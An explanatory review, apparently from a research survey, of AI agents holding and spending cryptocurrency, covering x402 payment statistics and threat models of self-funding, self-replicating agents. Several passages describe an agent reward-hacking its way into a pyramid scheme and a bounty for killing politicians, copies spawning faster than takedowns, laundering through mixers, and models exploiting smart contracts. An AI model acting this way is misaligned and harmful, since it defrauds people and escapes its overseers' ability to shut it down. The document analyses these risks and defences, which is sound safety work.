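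With x402, the agent signs 1,000 authorisations and sends 2,000 requests, two for each report. It pays $10 and no fees. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that gas for 136.7 million x402 payments on Base cost about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. At that rate, the facilitator would pay about $2.60 to settle $10 of sales. One-cent payments are cheap for the agent partly because another company pays for the gas.

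Sellers can reduce the gas by combining many calls into one settlement, a feature that Coinbase has added to x402. If the weather service did this for all 1,000 reports, the gas would fall to a fraction of a cent. The ledger would show one payment of $10 instead of 1,000 payments of one cent, even though the agent had bought the same reports. The number of payments is therefore a poor measure of how much agents buy.

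If the owner wants the agent to stop at $5, the type of wallet determines whether that limit is enforced. A company-run wallet or programmable account with that limit would reject the 501st one-cent payment, but an agent with a self-held wallet could keep spending until its money ran out. A bank's usual alerts might not help. A rule that flags large transfers would miss one-cent payments, and one that flags hundreds of payments a day would flag nearly every agent that pays this way.

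### How much people and software use x402

Chainalysis and TRM Labs, two companies that analyse blockchain records, have published counts of x402 payments that appear to differ widely. According to BTC-ECHO, Chainalysis's *Geography of Crypto Report 2026* counts more than 138 million x402 payments on Base since the launch in May 2025. TRM Labs's *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) counts 198.9 million settlements, worth $52.7 million, on three blockchains: Base, Solana and Polygon. Ling and colleagues made an independent count.

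| | Chainalysis | TRM Labs | Ling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchains | Base | Base, Solana and Polygon | Base, with a separate count for Solana |
| Period | May 2025 to September 2026 | From May 2025; published 9 September 2026 | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 |
| Payments | Over 138 million | 198.9 million | 136.7 million on Base; 49.5 million on Solana |
| Value | Not part of the headline count | $52.7 million | $44.1 million on Base; $9.0 million on Solana |

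Most of the gap between Chainalysis's and TRM's figures comes from the number of blockchains they cover. Chainalysis's figure for Base plus the Solana payments that Ling and colleagues found comes to about 187 million, and Polygon could account for much of the remaining gap.

The two counts for Base are harder to reconcile. Ling and colleagues had already counted 136.7 million transfers by 23 June, and activity continued after that. Cryptopolitan reports $191,816 of x402 payments on Base in the week of 17 August, when the average payment across all networks was just under four cents, which suggests millions of payments a week. Chainalysis's total for September should therefore be much higher than 136.7 million. The two teams must be using different rules. Ling and colleagues count a transfer only if it produces a particular event in USDC's records and comes from one of 30 known facilitators.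 Chainalysis's earlier total of 100 million, in June, covered transactions by "wallets interacting with" x402, according to Roy's *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*.

TRM's figures give an average of about 26 cents per payment, but a typical payment is much smaller. More than 87% of payments are between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents, according to *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, a Turkish news report on the Chainalysis study. A small number of large payments raises the average.

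### How many of the payments come from agents

Chainalysis sees signs of regular use. Among wallets that made payments on at least two days, 70.6% of those first funded in the third quarter of 2025 received more money within 30 days, compared with 89.3% of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026. The median time between a wallet's first funding and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. These trends show that people increasingly set up wallets specifically for x402, but not that AI systems make the payments. Someone running a script to inflate the figures would also fund new wallets and use them at once.

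TRM tried to separate agents' payments from the rest. Hodge first removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This cut the total value by about half, to $25.62 million. Hodge then applied two tests to the payers. The permissive test accepted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test also required this pattern to last for months, and required the payer either to have used more than one seller or to appear in a public register of agents.

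By these tests, between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining value came from agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over the whole period. These are percentages of dollar value, so they don't measure what share of the 198.9 million payments agents made. Hodge also puts agents' current spending at $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which is consistent with the strict test.

Even the permissive test could miss many agents. It assumes that an agent shops around and pays different prices, while a script pays the same price repeatedly. The agent that bought 1,000 weather reports at one cent each would fail, and Hodge acknowledges that this is a problem for single-purpose agents in general. An agent that held a large balance and spent nothing wouldn't appear in any of these counts, though it would matter a lot to someone assessing what resources an AI system has.

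Ling and colleagues instead checked whether the money ever reached an independent party, by tracing where each payer's funds came from and where the seller sent the proceeds. On Base, 21.2% of payments were fictitious, because the money went back to the same wallet or stayed in a closed loop. Almost all of the self-payments came from three wallets, which made a combined 27 million payments in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of one another.

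Another 63.8% of the payments took place within groups of linked wallets. In one group, a single source gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which returned 98% of the money to the source. Ling and colleagues don't call these payments fraudulent, since a legitimate company that manages wallets for many customers might leave similar traces. But the payments aren't evidence that independent buyers are using x402.

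Only 15% of payments reached someone outside a known group, and the researchers could trace just $187,861 of that money to services advertised in Coinbase's public catalogue. The $187,861 is a minimum for independent trade, because sellers don't have to advertise there. Fictitious payments make the totals easy to inflate, because the operator gets its money back and the facilitator pays the gas fees.

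### Why an address does not reveal an AI

A signature proves only that someone or something used the matching key. The buyer in an x402 payment can be an AI agent, an ordinary script or an app that a person is operating, and all three leave the same record on the blockchain. The buyer's and seller's computers handle the request, price and delivery over the web. The blockchain records only a transfer of USDC that the payer authorised in advance, without labelling it as an x402 payment. The facilitator's account submits the transfer, so an analyst who looks only at the transaction's sender will mistake the facilitator for the customer.

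On other blockchain markets, investigators recognise automated trading by signs such as identical amounts, regular timing and many wallets funded from one source. Ling and colleagues explain that these signs don't work for agents, because real agents are automated too. They pay fixed prices, may run on a schedule, and often get their money from a company that funds thousands of them. One address also doesn't necessarily mean one agent, because software can create any number of addresses.

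Despite this, some published data counts every x402 payment as made by an agent. Dune, a blockchain data company, includes x402 settlements in its "agentic payments" dataset and classifies them with high confidence as commerce. The dataset can help measure the protocol's traffic, but the fictitious payments on Base make the label misleading.

Public registers could help if agents' owners used them honestly. The best known is ERC-8004, which launched in January 2026 and lets anyone record an agent's identity and payment address on a blockchain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid registration file and at least one working service. Most of the others were placeholders. Registration is also voluntary, so an agent whose owner wanted to hide it,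 or that was acting without its owner's knowledge, could stay off the register.

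## The case that money in an agent's own hands is a new danger

In a paper published in 2025 and revised in 2026, Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency lets an AI agent do harm in ways that a bank account or card does not. Part of the danger they describe is that an investigator who cannot tell AI systems from people on a blockchain may be unable to find an AI system that is causing harm. Qu and colleagues go further and describe an agent that pays for its own servers and copies itself faster than anyone can shut it down.

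### Four properties of a blockchain

Marino and Juels start with how blockchains work. No authority controls a blockchain, so a government that wanted to halt a payment would need control of most of the computers that maintain the ledger. Completed payments cannot be reversed, and neither can most smart contracts. Users are pseudonymous. Strangers can also do business without trusting each other, since a smart contract can hold the buyer's money until the seller meets the agreed conditions.

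Honest users benefit from these properties, but each one also removes a chance for somebody to interrupt a harmful plan. Without them, a bank might refuse a payment, a court might order its return, the police might learn the payer's name, or an accomplice might back out for fear of not being paid.

Human criminals already use cryptocurrency for these reasons, but police can still arrest a fraudster whose funds they can't seize. If the criminal is an AI program, they might still prosecute whoever released it, but they can't arrest the program itself or switch it off if it runs on machines that nobody has identified.

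### A pyramid scheme run by an agent

In Marino and Juels's main example, an owner gives an agent some cryptocurrency and tells it to increase its holdings. The agent publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme, in which money from new investors pays the earlier ones. The owner never asked for fraud, but the agent has found a harmful shortcut to its goal, which researchers call reward hacking. Marino and Juels expect agents to often take such shortcuts to get money, because money helps with almost any goal. One coding agent, ROME, has already mined cryptocurrency during training without being told to.

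They name three kinds of possible harm. One, which they call "autonomy", is that people may be unable to stop the agent from using its money. Nobody can delete the contract, so it keeps taking deposits after the authorities discover it, and no court can reverse victims' payments. While the agent is running, it can collect the proceeds and spend them on something else, such as compute for a cyberattack. Because payments can't be reversed, ordinary mistakes are also expensive, as the owners of the agents Lobstar Wilde and AIxbt have found.

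"Anonymity" is the difficulty of tracing the scheme to the agent behind it. Without that link, investigators don't know which agent to shut down or how many others are running similar schemes. An agent that raised money through routine trading instead of fraud might be even harder to notice, because its transactions would look like any other trader's.

"Automaticity" is the agent's ability to recruit help through a contract that pays automatically. In the example, the agent bets some of its proceeds on the deaths of politicians, then publishes a second contract that offers a bounty for killing them. A killer wouldn't need to trust the agent or know that it was an AI, and the offer would stand even after someone shut the agent down.

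The bounty is the least convincing part of the scenario. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, can't observe a death. It would need an outside data service, known as an oracle, to report one, and whoever ran the oracle could refuse. Smart contracts work better for goods that software can check, such as a data file. An AI actor is more likely to get help from innocent parties. Marino and Juels point out that a company selling compute through a smart contract might serve a harmful agent without knowing it. A seller that uses x402 might do the same.

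### Access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability

AI developers test new models for "dangerous capabilities", abilities that would let a model do great harm. Resource acquisition and self-replication are standard examples. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that both appear in the threat models that METR, OpenAI and DeepMind use.

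Marino and Juels argue that access to cryptocurrency should count as a dangerous capability in itself. In their view, cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that acquiring it is almost the same as acquiring resources. An agent could also use it to gain other capabilities that AI developers list as dangerous, by buying a server for a copy of itself, stolen passwords for a cyberattack, the services of a disinformation firm, or the compute to train another AI system.

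This argument conflates access to a wallet with the ability to fill it. The dangerous ability is getting money, by earning it, stealing it or persuading people to hand it over. An agent that can do none of these can spend only what its owner put in the wallet.

There is some evidence that models could steal money to fund themselves. Schneier on Security's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* describes a test set of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 developed attacks worth a combined $4.6 million on the contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. Developers have since released stronger models. The researchers set the models this task, so the result doesn't show whether they would steal without being asked.

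The result supports a narrower version of Marino and Juels's claim. Developers already test whether models can find flaws in software, and on a blockchain some of those flaws give direct access to money. An agent that exploits one needs no employer or bank, only an address and a little money for network fees. Refusing to give an agent a wallet therefore offers little protection against this kind of theft. Marino and Juels recommend testing every agent for its ability to use blockchains, including agents whose developers never intended them to.

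### The self-sovereign agent

A self-sovereign agent pays for its own continued operation without a human sponsor. Qu and colleagues define it by four properties:

- Operational independence: it carries out tasks without a person overseeing it in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it obtains and manages enough money, compute and services to keep running without a fixed sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself between machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
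- Adaptive capability: it changes its methods or tools when conditions change.

They expect agents to gain these properties in stages.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts, compute and money | The sponsor, by ending the program or revoking its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold and spend its own money, and earn at least what it costs to run | The company that hosts it or controls an account it needs |
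| 3. Replication-persistent | Rent new machines and start copies that inherit its keys and memory | Shutdowns that outpace copying; new rules or market conditions that defeat its methods |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Rewrite its own strategies, tools and code, and test the changes | No single party, though it could still run out of money or fail to adapt |

Qu and colleagues consider cryptocurrency necessary from Level 2 onwards, because an agent can't open a bank account in its own name. But a wallet is only part of what an agent needs to be independent, and Allen and colleagues warn against mistaking automated payment for independence.

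Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d'un agent IA OpenClaw* reports that in February 2026 an agent belonging to the developer Roland Bewick rented a server with Bitcoin, bought model calls and started a second agent. This is the copying step of Level 3, but the report relies mainly on Bewick's own account and gives no evidence that either agent earned enough to cover its costs.

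Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024, comes closer to the definition. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), Spore.fun's agents hold their own wallets, issue cryptocurrency tokens to cover their running costs and breed successors. Some of these successors have survived, while others have died out. Qu and colleagues consider such projects fragile because most have a single source of income, typically the sale of novelty tokens, and a change in one platform's policy could end that income.

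Another developer, Sigil Wen, claims to have built the first AI that funds, improves and copies itself without human intervention. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports an objection from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, that AI models run on the systems of centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies can close an agent's account. The agent could instead run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, but it would have to rent machines powerful enough to run it.

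An agent of this kind could do harm without rejecting its developer's goal. Qu and colleagues assume that a goal such as making money stays fixed while the agent adjusts its methods. If spam or phishing earned more than honest work, the agent might drift towards them. Qu and colleagues expect alignment training to make this less likely but not to rule it out over long periods.

### When copies start faster than people can stop them

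Once an agent can copy itself, shutting down one machine is no longer enough to stop it. Qu and colleagues state the condition for persistence as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning new working copies must start faster than people shut existing ones down.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, turn a similar idea into an equation from population biology. Suppose N systems are active and each makes one attempt to add more. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ the average number of systems that a success adds, and μ the fraction of systems lost in the time an attempt takes. Over that time, the population changes on average by about

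N × (κq − μ)

The population therefore grows only if q is greater than μ/κ.

Suppose an agent has ten copies. Each tries once a week to set up another and succeeds 20% of the time, so the ten copies produce two new ones on average in the first week.

| Copies shut down each week | Net change each week | Average number after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +10% | About 26 |
| 20% | None | 10 |
| 30% | −10% | 3 or 4 |

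In this example, raising the weekly shutdown rate from 10% to 30% is enough to turn growth into decline, so defenders don't need to find every copy. The agent is also more vulnerable than the averages indicate if all ten copies rent from one company or share one wallet, because a single decision could then stop them all, however fast they had been spreading.

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, simulated a population of this kind, a fleet of servers that share freely licensed videos and hold Bitcoin. Every twelve hours, each server follows fixed rules to decide whether to extend its lease, pay for a new server, or send its remaining money to the richest server it can find before its own lease expires. With a lump sum of €10,000, the fleet grew to 33 servers, but the money ran out on day 153. With simulated income, the fleet kept 40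 to 80 servers running over 510 days, during which 268 started and 190 ended.

Fixed rules were enough to run this fleet, so an agent doesn't need great intelligence to pay for copies of itself, though it does need income. For a time, the fleet with the lump sum started servers faster than it lost them, but only by spending its capital. Each server also checked its makers' shared code repository every minute and installed any update, so whoever controlled the repository could have changed or stopped the whole fleet.

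Copying doesn't always require payment. The systems in Crawley and Tanaka's model can spread by breaking into computers, stealing access keys for model services, or recruiting agents that are already running. If larger groups are better at these things, there may be a critical size below which a population shrinks and above which it grows, even though the individual agents are no more capable. A safety test on a few agents could then miss the danger. Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy model, not a forecast. It assumes that large groups lose the same fraction of their members as small ones, although large groups might be easier to detect.

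The ability to replicate also doesn't prove that agents will try to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute in which agents' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but no agent attempted it spontaneously.

### Which steps need cryptocurrency

Marino and Juels claim that these harms are new even compared with the harms of giving agents ordinary money. One way to test this claim is to compare an AI actor that holds its own wallet with one that uses a card under delegated payment.

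| Step | With a card that a person can cancel | What cryptocurrency changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rent a machine for a copy | Possible until the owner, bank or seller objects | The agent needs no cardholder, if the seller accepts cryptocurrency |
| Keep a fraud going after its discovery | A bank can freeze the proceeds | The contract can keep taking deposits |
| Conceal who is paying | Requires a false or stolen identity | New addresses cost almost nothing |
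| Hire a stranger | The stranger has to trust the payer | A contract guarantees payment, if software can check the work |
| Keep many copies running | Cancelling the card cuts off every copy that relies on it | Each copy can have its own wallet |
| Take over machines by hacking | No payment needed | Nothing |

The persistence condition applies whatever kind of money the copies use, even if they use none. Cryptocurrency matters because it can lower the takedown rate. If the copies share a card, its owner can cancel it and stop the funding of every copy, and each one ends when its prepaid time runs out. If the copies have separate wallets, somebody has to find the machines and shut them down.

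The size of this advantage depends on the cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels write that blockchain accounts can never be frozen, but acknowledge that stablecoins such as USDC and Tether are an exception. An agent that pays in USDC through x402 therefore lacks part of the protection their argument relies on. Bitcoin has no issuer who could freeze it, but its value fluctuates, and the agent would have to find sellers who accept it.

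Marino and Juels recognise that custodial wallet companies can also intervene, as can the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. They reply that an agent could pick an exchange with lax checks or use a mixer, a service that hides a payment's trail. It might not need to convert its money at all, since people increasingly spend stablecoins directly. They cite an estimate that stablecoin transactions in Turkey exceed 4% of the country's annual GDP. They also point out that criminals launder money through stablecoins even though the coins can be frozen.

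These replies show that the controls don't stop everyone. They are less persuasive about an AI actor that has to pay rent every month, since it would need to get past the controls repeatedly without the documents and personal contacts that human launderers have. Marino and Juels also suggest that stablecoin issuers could ask for proof of human approval before unusual transactions, but they concede that an agent might trick people into giving it.

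Qu and colleagues respond to doubts about whether anyone would build a self-sovereign agent and whether it could last. They answer the objection that developers want agents they can control by arguing that independence protects a profitable agent from account bans, and that some people would release one purely as an experiment. Legal liability might not deter people who act anonymously or maliciously. They accept that agents can't yet support themselves reliably, but argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow line of work, or only some of the time.

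Qu and colleagues' answer on central control is weaker. They argue that cloud companies and governments can affect how common such agents become but not whether they exist. Yet by their own persistence condition, a line of copies would die out if hosts closed copies faster than new ones started, so hosts would not have to prevent every launch. Someone could always launch another line, and they add that even rare agents could matter, as early malware and botnets did. The damage from a short-lived line would depend on what its agents could do and how long they ran.

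## The case that a wallet by itself changes little

Companies that sell wallets for AI agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because it can then earn, spend and survive without help. In their survey, Allen and colleagues list this claim among the common misconceptions about AI and cryptocurrency. Several of them work for blockchain companies and industry partners helped fund the survey, so they have no obvious reason to play down what wallets can do. Their objection is also relevant to Qu and colleagues' account of self-sovereign agents, in which an agent becomes free of its sponsor by having its own money.

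### Two meanings of autonomy

AI researchers call a system autonomous if it acts on what it perceives and has learned, instead of strictly following rules somebody wrote in advance. Allen and colleagues call this intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers also call smart contracts autonomous, but they mean that outsiders can't easily tamper with a contract, censor it or shut it down. Allen and colleagues call this execution autonomy.

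A smart contract that pays out a fixed sum every month has execution autonomy but no judgement. An AI agent on a rented server may be able to plan a week's work by itself, but an administrator can switch off the server at any time.

Suppose the agent's developer now gives it a wallet. The only change is that the agent can pay for things without waiting for a person to approve each payment. It doesn't plan any better, and the administrator can still switch off the server. Allen and colleagues describe the change as automation and point out that it doesn't require a blockchain, because software can already use conventional financial services. Mastercard's pilot, in which software paid suppliers within an approved budget, supports their point.

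In their survey, Allen and colleagues accept a weaker version of the sellers' claim. A blockchain processes a payment from an AI agent like any other, whereas a bank or card company can refuse a payment because software sent it. This matters to anyone who expects a company or government to block their payments. For other uses, Allen and colleagues want the industry to measure how much better cryptocurrency is than ordinary payment systems, because so far the industry has mostly shown that agents can pay with cryptocurrency.

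Allen and colleagues go too far when they write that a wallet does not make an agent harder to shut down. This is true if the developer still controls the server. But if the agent has opened its own account with a hosting company and pays the bill from a self-held wallet, the developer can no longer stop it by cancelling the server or letting the bill go unpaid. The hosting company still can, but it may not know that anything is wrong with a customer who pays on time.

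### Buying compute as an ordinary skill

A separate reason to doubt that wallets matter much concerns what AI systems can do. In May 2024, Segerie argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that AI safety researchers were neglecting the danger of systems that rent machines and copy themselves onto them. Segerie thought that if such systems also learned to avoid detection, people would probably never get rid of them.

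Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that he did not find this threat very compelling. He argued that most people could do the tasks involved in buying compute, while the more plausible routes to disaster require hacking at or above the level of a human expert. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, objected that a system would need to be a decent software engineer to copy itself in this way. Ngo conceded that this was probably right, but a decent engineer is still far less skilled than an expert hacker.

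If Ngo is right, money is rarely what holds a system back. A weak system with a wallet could rent a server but couldn't do much harm with it. A system that could break into well-defended computers could steal money or take over machines, so refusing it a wallet would achieve little. The wallet would make a difference only to a system skilled enough to do harm with rented machines but not to get money or machines on its own.

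That middle group may be shrinking. Allen and colleagues report that Anthropic's model Mythos has found and exploited previously unknown software flaws without human help. As more models gain this skill, more of them could steal resources they can't buy.

However, Ngo assumes that an AI system that can do expert work can also do ordinary work, and buying compute may be an exception. Allen and colleagues cite tests by Black and colleagues in which models could start rented machines and write programs that spread by themselves, but could not complete the whole process of copying themselves to outside computers. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. The models dated from 2025, so newer ones might do better.

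People need no great ability to pass identity checks, but an AI system has no legal identity, and becoming a better programmer would not give it one. It could use its skills to forge documents or persuade somebody to lend their name. If it had a wallet, it could also avoid the check by finding a seller that accepted cryptocurrency without asking for identification, and the wallet would then have made possible a purchase that its general ability had not.

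Ngo also doubted that an escaped system could keep up with the leading AI companies. It would have to improve as fast as they did with far less compute, while hiding from people who were trying to shut it down. If it spent millions of dollars, it would look like a large criminal organisation and attract the police. Ngo worried more about the millions of other AI systems, some of them possibly misaligned, that people would meanwhile be deploying on sensitive work such as AI research. Those systems would not need a wallet, because their owners would already be paying for the compute.

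Hjalmar Wijk, who joined the exchange, agreed that escaped systems were unlikely to compete with companies with many more processors. But he thought it might be very hard to shut down every copy of a roughly human-level system, especially if the copies worked in dozens or hundreds of separate groups, each with its own security. He compared these groups to insurgencies and hacker networks, which governments have seldom managed to eliminate.

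Greenblatt worried that if governments or companies decided to slow AI development, escaped systems might go on improving in the meantime. He guessed that their presence could make a serious attempt at slowing down about 20% less likely to work. Ngo replied that a world able to agree on such a slowdown could also cut off most of these systems' resources.

The three also disagreed about how easily an AI system could be stopped from buying compute. Ngo expected that stopping it from making money through crime would be hard, but that stopping it from spending the proceeds on compute would be relatively easy. If so, a wallet full of stolen cryptocurrency would be worth little to it. Greenblatt and Wijk thought too many people and companies sold or rented out processors for anyone to block such purchases.

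### Who controlled Truth Terminal's money

The best-known story about an AI system with its own money concerns Truth Terminal, a bot that posts on the social network X. Some people consider it the first AI millionaire, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) describes the bot's creator, Andy Ayrey, as a performance artist and independent researcher. Ayrey built the bot on an openly available Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which he trained further on conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude.

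The bot's first large sum was a gift from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who asked it in July 2024 what it needed. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, it asked for a processor of its own, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security. Andreessen accepted these terms and sent $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the bot had posted.

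Arkham (2024), a company that analyses blockchain data, says the bot created the wallet and replied with its address. But an address doesn't show who can spend the money. According to IQ.wiki, Ayrey posted that he managed the wallet himself and would transfer it to a legal entity. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* adds that Ayrey could change the bot's code or shut it down at any time, and argues that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to a person.

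The millions came later, from GOAT, a "memecoin", or cryptocurrency token people trade mainly as a joke or a bet on its popularity. Somebody launched it in October 2024 in response to Truth Terminal's posts about an obscene internet meme. Ayrey admitted, according to Protos, that neither he nor the bot created it. The bot endorsed the token, traders rushed to buy it, and the total value of GOAT tokens rose above $400 million. The bot's wallet held 1.93 million of them, worth about $832,000 according to IQ.wiki.

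Other people then sent the wallet their own tokens, hoping the bot would promote them. Index.vn cites an estimate of around $40 million for the whole wallet, of which GOAT made up only about $1.5 million. Much of this wealth existed only on paper. CryptoRank counts more than 500 kinds of token in the wallet and notes that selling them would have destroyed the projects that issued them. A small token may have few buyers, so its price collapses when a large holder starts to sell.

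Ayrey also decided what to do with the money. He compared the arrangement to a child star's trust fund and discussed spending proposals with the bot. It asked for $1 million to make a film, and for money to "buy" Andreessen. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey arranged a private sale of the wallet's holdings of another memecoin, Fartcoin, on condition that the buyer hold the tokens responsibly. In 2025 he registered a non-profit, Truth Collective, to manage the assets, according to *AI bot becomes crypto millionaire and demands to be recognized as human*.

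Truth Terminal therefore never had a self-held wallet during the periods these reports cover. A person controlled the keys and approved the spending, so the arrangement was human-paid. The bot's fame as a millionaire is not evidence that AI systems can support themselves. This fits what Allen and colleagues would predict.

The bot's case is less reassuring about how an AI system might get money in the first place. Its posts attracted a $50,000 gift and a large number of donated tokens, even though it could not sign transactions. At $1 an hour per graphics processor, the price Segerie uses as an illustration, $50,000 would rent eight processors for about 260 days. The bot would have needed Ayrey's agreement to spend the money that way, though he had been willing to listen to its requests. But its success also depended on novelty and a speculative market, and a bot with something to hide could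 hardly seek the same publicity.

### How far the two arguments conflict

Ari Juels contributed to both sides. He and Marino wrote the case for treating cryptocurrency as a new danger, and he and Giulia Fanti edited the survey. This doesn't show that Juels changed his mind, because the survey has more than two dozen authors and doesn't identify who wrote the passage on wallets.

Allen and colleagues use the term "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" for AI agents that nobody can shut down. An agent can meet this definition without a wallet, since it could run on stolen machines without paying for anything. Somebody might release such an agent deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape and copy itself. Allen and colleagues are most concerned about agents on decentralised infrastructure, where many independent owners supply the machines and no single company is in charge.

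This warning is consistent with the survey's dismissal of wallets, because the danger comes from combining the two technologies:

| | A sponsor pays for the machines | The agent pays from a self-held wallet |
|---|---|---|
| One cloud company supplies the machines | The sponsor or the company can stop the agent | The company can stop the agent |
| Many independent owners supply the machines | The sponsor can stop the agent by ending payment | No single party can stop the agent, provided it can keep moving between machines and its money cannot be frozen |

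Marino and Juels's pyramid scheme is also compatible with the survey. In it, an agent without execution autonomy uses a wallet to create a smart contract that has it. The owner could switch off the agent within the hour, and the contract would still take deposits.

The main disagreement is over whether giving an agent cryptocurrency is more dangerous than giving it ordinary money. Marino and Juels want developers to treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself. According to the survey's section on misconceptions, a wallet gives an agent convenient access to financial services, but conventional systems can offer similar functions. On that view, an agent with a company card should worry developers about as much as one with a wallet and the same budget.

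Which view is right depends on how long the harmful plan takes. If an agent needs one server for one hour to carry out an attack, a card is as good as a wallet, because the owner is unlikely to cancel it in time. If the agent has to pay rent for months, the card's owner has many chances to notice and the bank has many chances to intervene. The survey's dismissal is therefore convincing for short plans, but Marino and Juels have the better argument for long ones, at least where the agent uses a currency that nobody can freeze.

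Other parts of the survey support them on this point. Allen and colleagues explain that a conventional platform can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, whereas a decentralised system has nobody to do either. They recommend spending caps and automatic "circuit breakers", which suspend an agent's permissions if it suddenly spends much faster than usual. The need for these measures implies that a wallet differs from a card.

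Allen and colleagues also see a gap in the law. In the United States, 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, places duties on businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency, but not on those who only use it. An agent that holds its own keys and pays others directly seems to count as a user. Prosecutors have since pursued people who ran mixers, arguing that keeping such a service going amounts to operating a business. Allen and colleagues write that if no human directs an agent's transactions, it is unclear whom the authorities could hold responsible.

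## The case for giving agents money under identified owners

One way to close this gap in responsibility is to require a person or company to answer for every agent that spends money. Supporters of this approach expect people to let agents spend money whether or not there is a safe way to do it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traveller who wants an agent to buy a flight. She could paste her card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to keep to a budget, but then only the agent's good behaviour would protect her money. South, Marro and colleagues would prefer the booking service to store the card, enforce a spending limit and know whom the agent represents.

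A more radical proposal would let the AI system itself own the money. Supporters argue that owning property would give a capable system a reason to trade with humans instead of fighting them.

### Naming the person behind an agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that training agents to behave well won't be enough, just as driving lessons don't remove the need for traffic lights. It proposes shared systems outside the agent, three of which would help establish who is behind a payment.

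The first, identity binding, verifies a person's or company's identity and links it to an agent or its actions. Like a car's number plate, the link doesn't have to reveal the owner's name to everyone. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for legal action.

An agent ID identifies one running instance of an agent, such as a particular chat session. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that a model's name, its version label and a hash of its weights wouldn't show an investigator which agent made a payment, because agents from the same release share all three. An ID could also connect an agent to any sub-agents it creates to split up a harmful task. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests linking each action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) considers IDs most justified where an AI system could have a large effect, such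 as in financial transactions.

Certification adds claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without human review. The user, the company deploying the agent or an outside auditor could make these claims, and a seller could refuse agents that lack a certificate. But a certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking. One study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Chan and colleagues also leave open when a certificate should be revoked, a difficult question because an agent's behaviour may change the longer it runs.

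### Delegation that a seller can check

South and colleagues describe how a user could prove that she had authorised an agent. They build on the system that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. Suppose she wants her agent to rent a server:

1. She signs in with an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed token stating who she is.
2. She registers the agent with the provider, or the agent's vendor does so automatically. A second token describes the agent and may list its abilities and limitations.
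3. She signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do. It also gives an expiry date or an address where a seller can check whether she has withdrawn permission.
4. The agent presents the tokens to a cloud company, which verifies them before renting out the server.

A delegation token can cover any digital service, including access to files and accounts, whereas the mandates in Google's AP2 cover purchases. South and colleagues recommend writing the most important limits as fixed rules about which resources the agent can reach. Ordinary software can enforce these rules even if someone has tricked the agent or the agent is pursuing its own goals.

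Revoking the token works only if the cloud company checks it again. A seller could save time by skipping the full sign-in procedure, but it would be less sure that the token was still valid. Revocation also doesn't switch off a server the agent has already rented, unless the cloud company decides to do that.

The scheme would reduce users' privacy, since the identity provider could follow a user's agents from one service to another. Chan and colleagues add that reduced anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and that leaked IDs would help attackers find valuable targets.

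### Agents that stay outside the system

An AI actor avoiding scrutiny has no reason to show an ID. Chan and colleagues therefore propose agent channels, which would separate agents' traffic from everyone else's. If a harmful program started to spread among agents, a payment company could close the agent channel and keep serving humans. The company could attract agents to the channel by offering faster service or allowing more requests.

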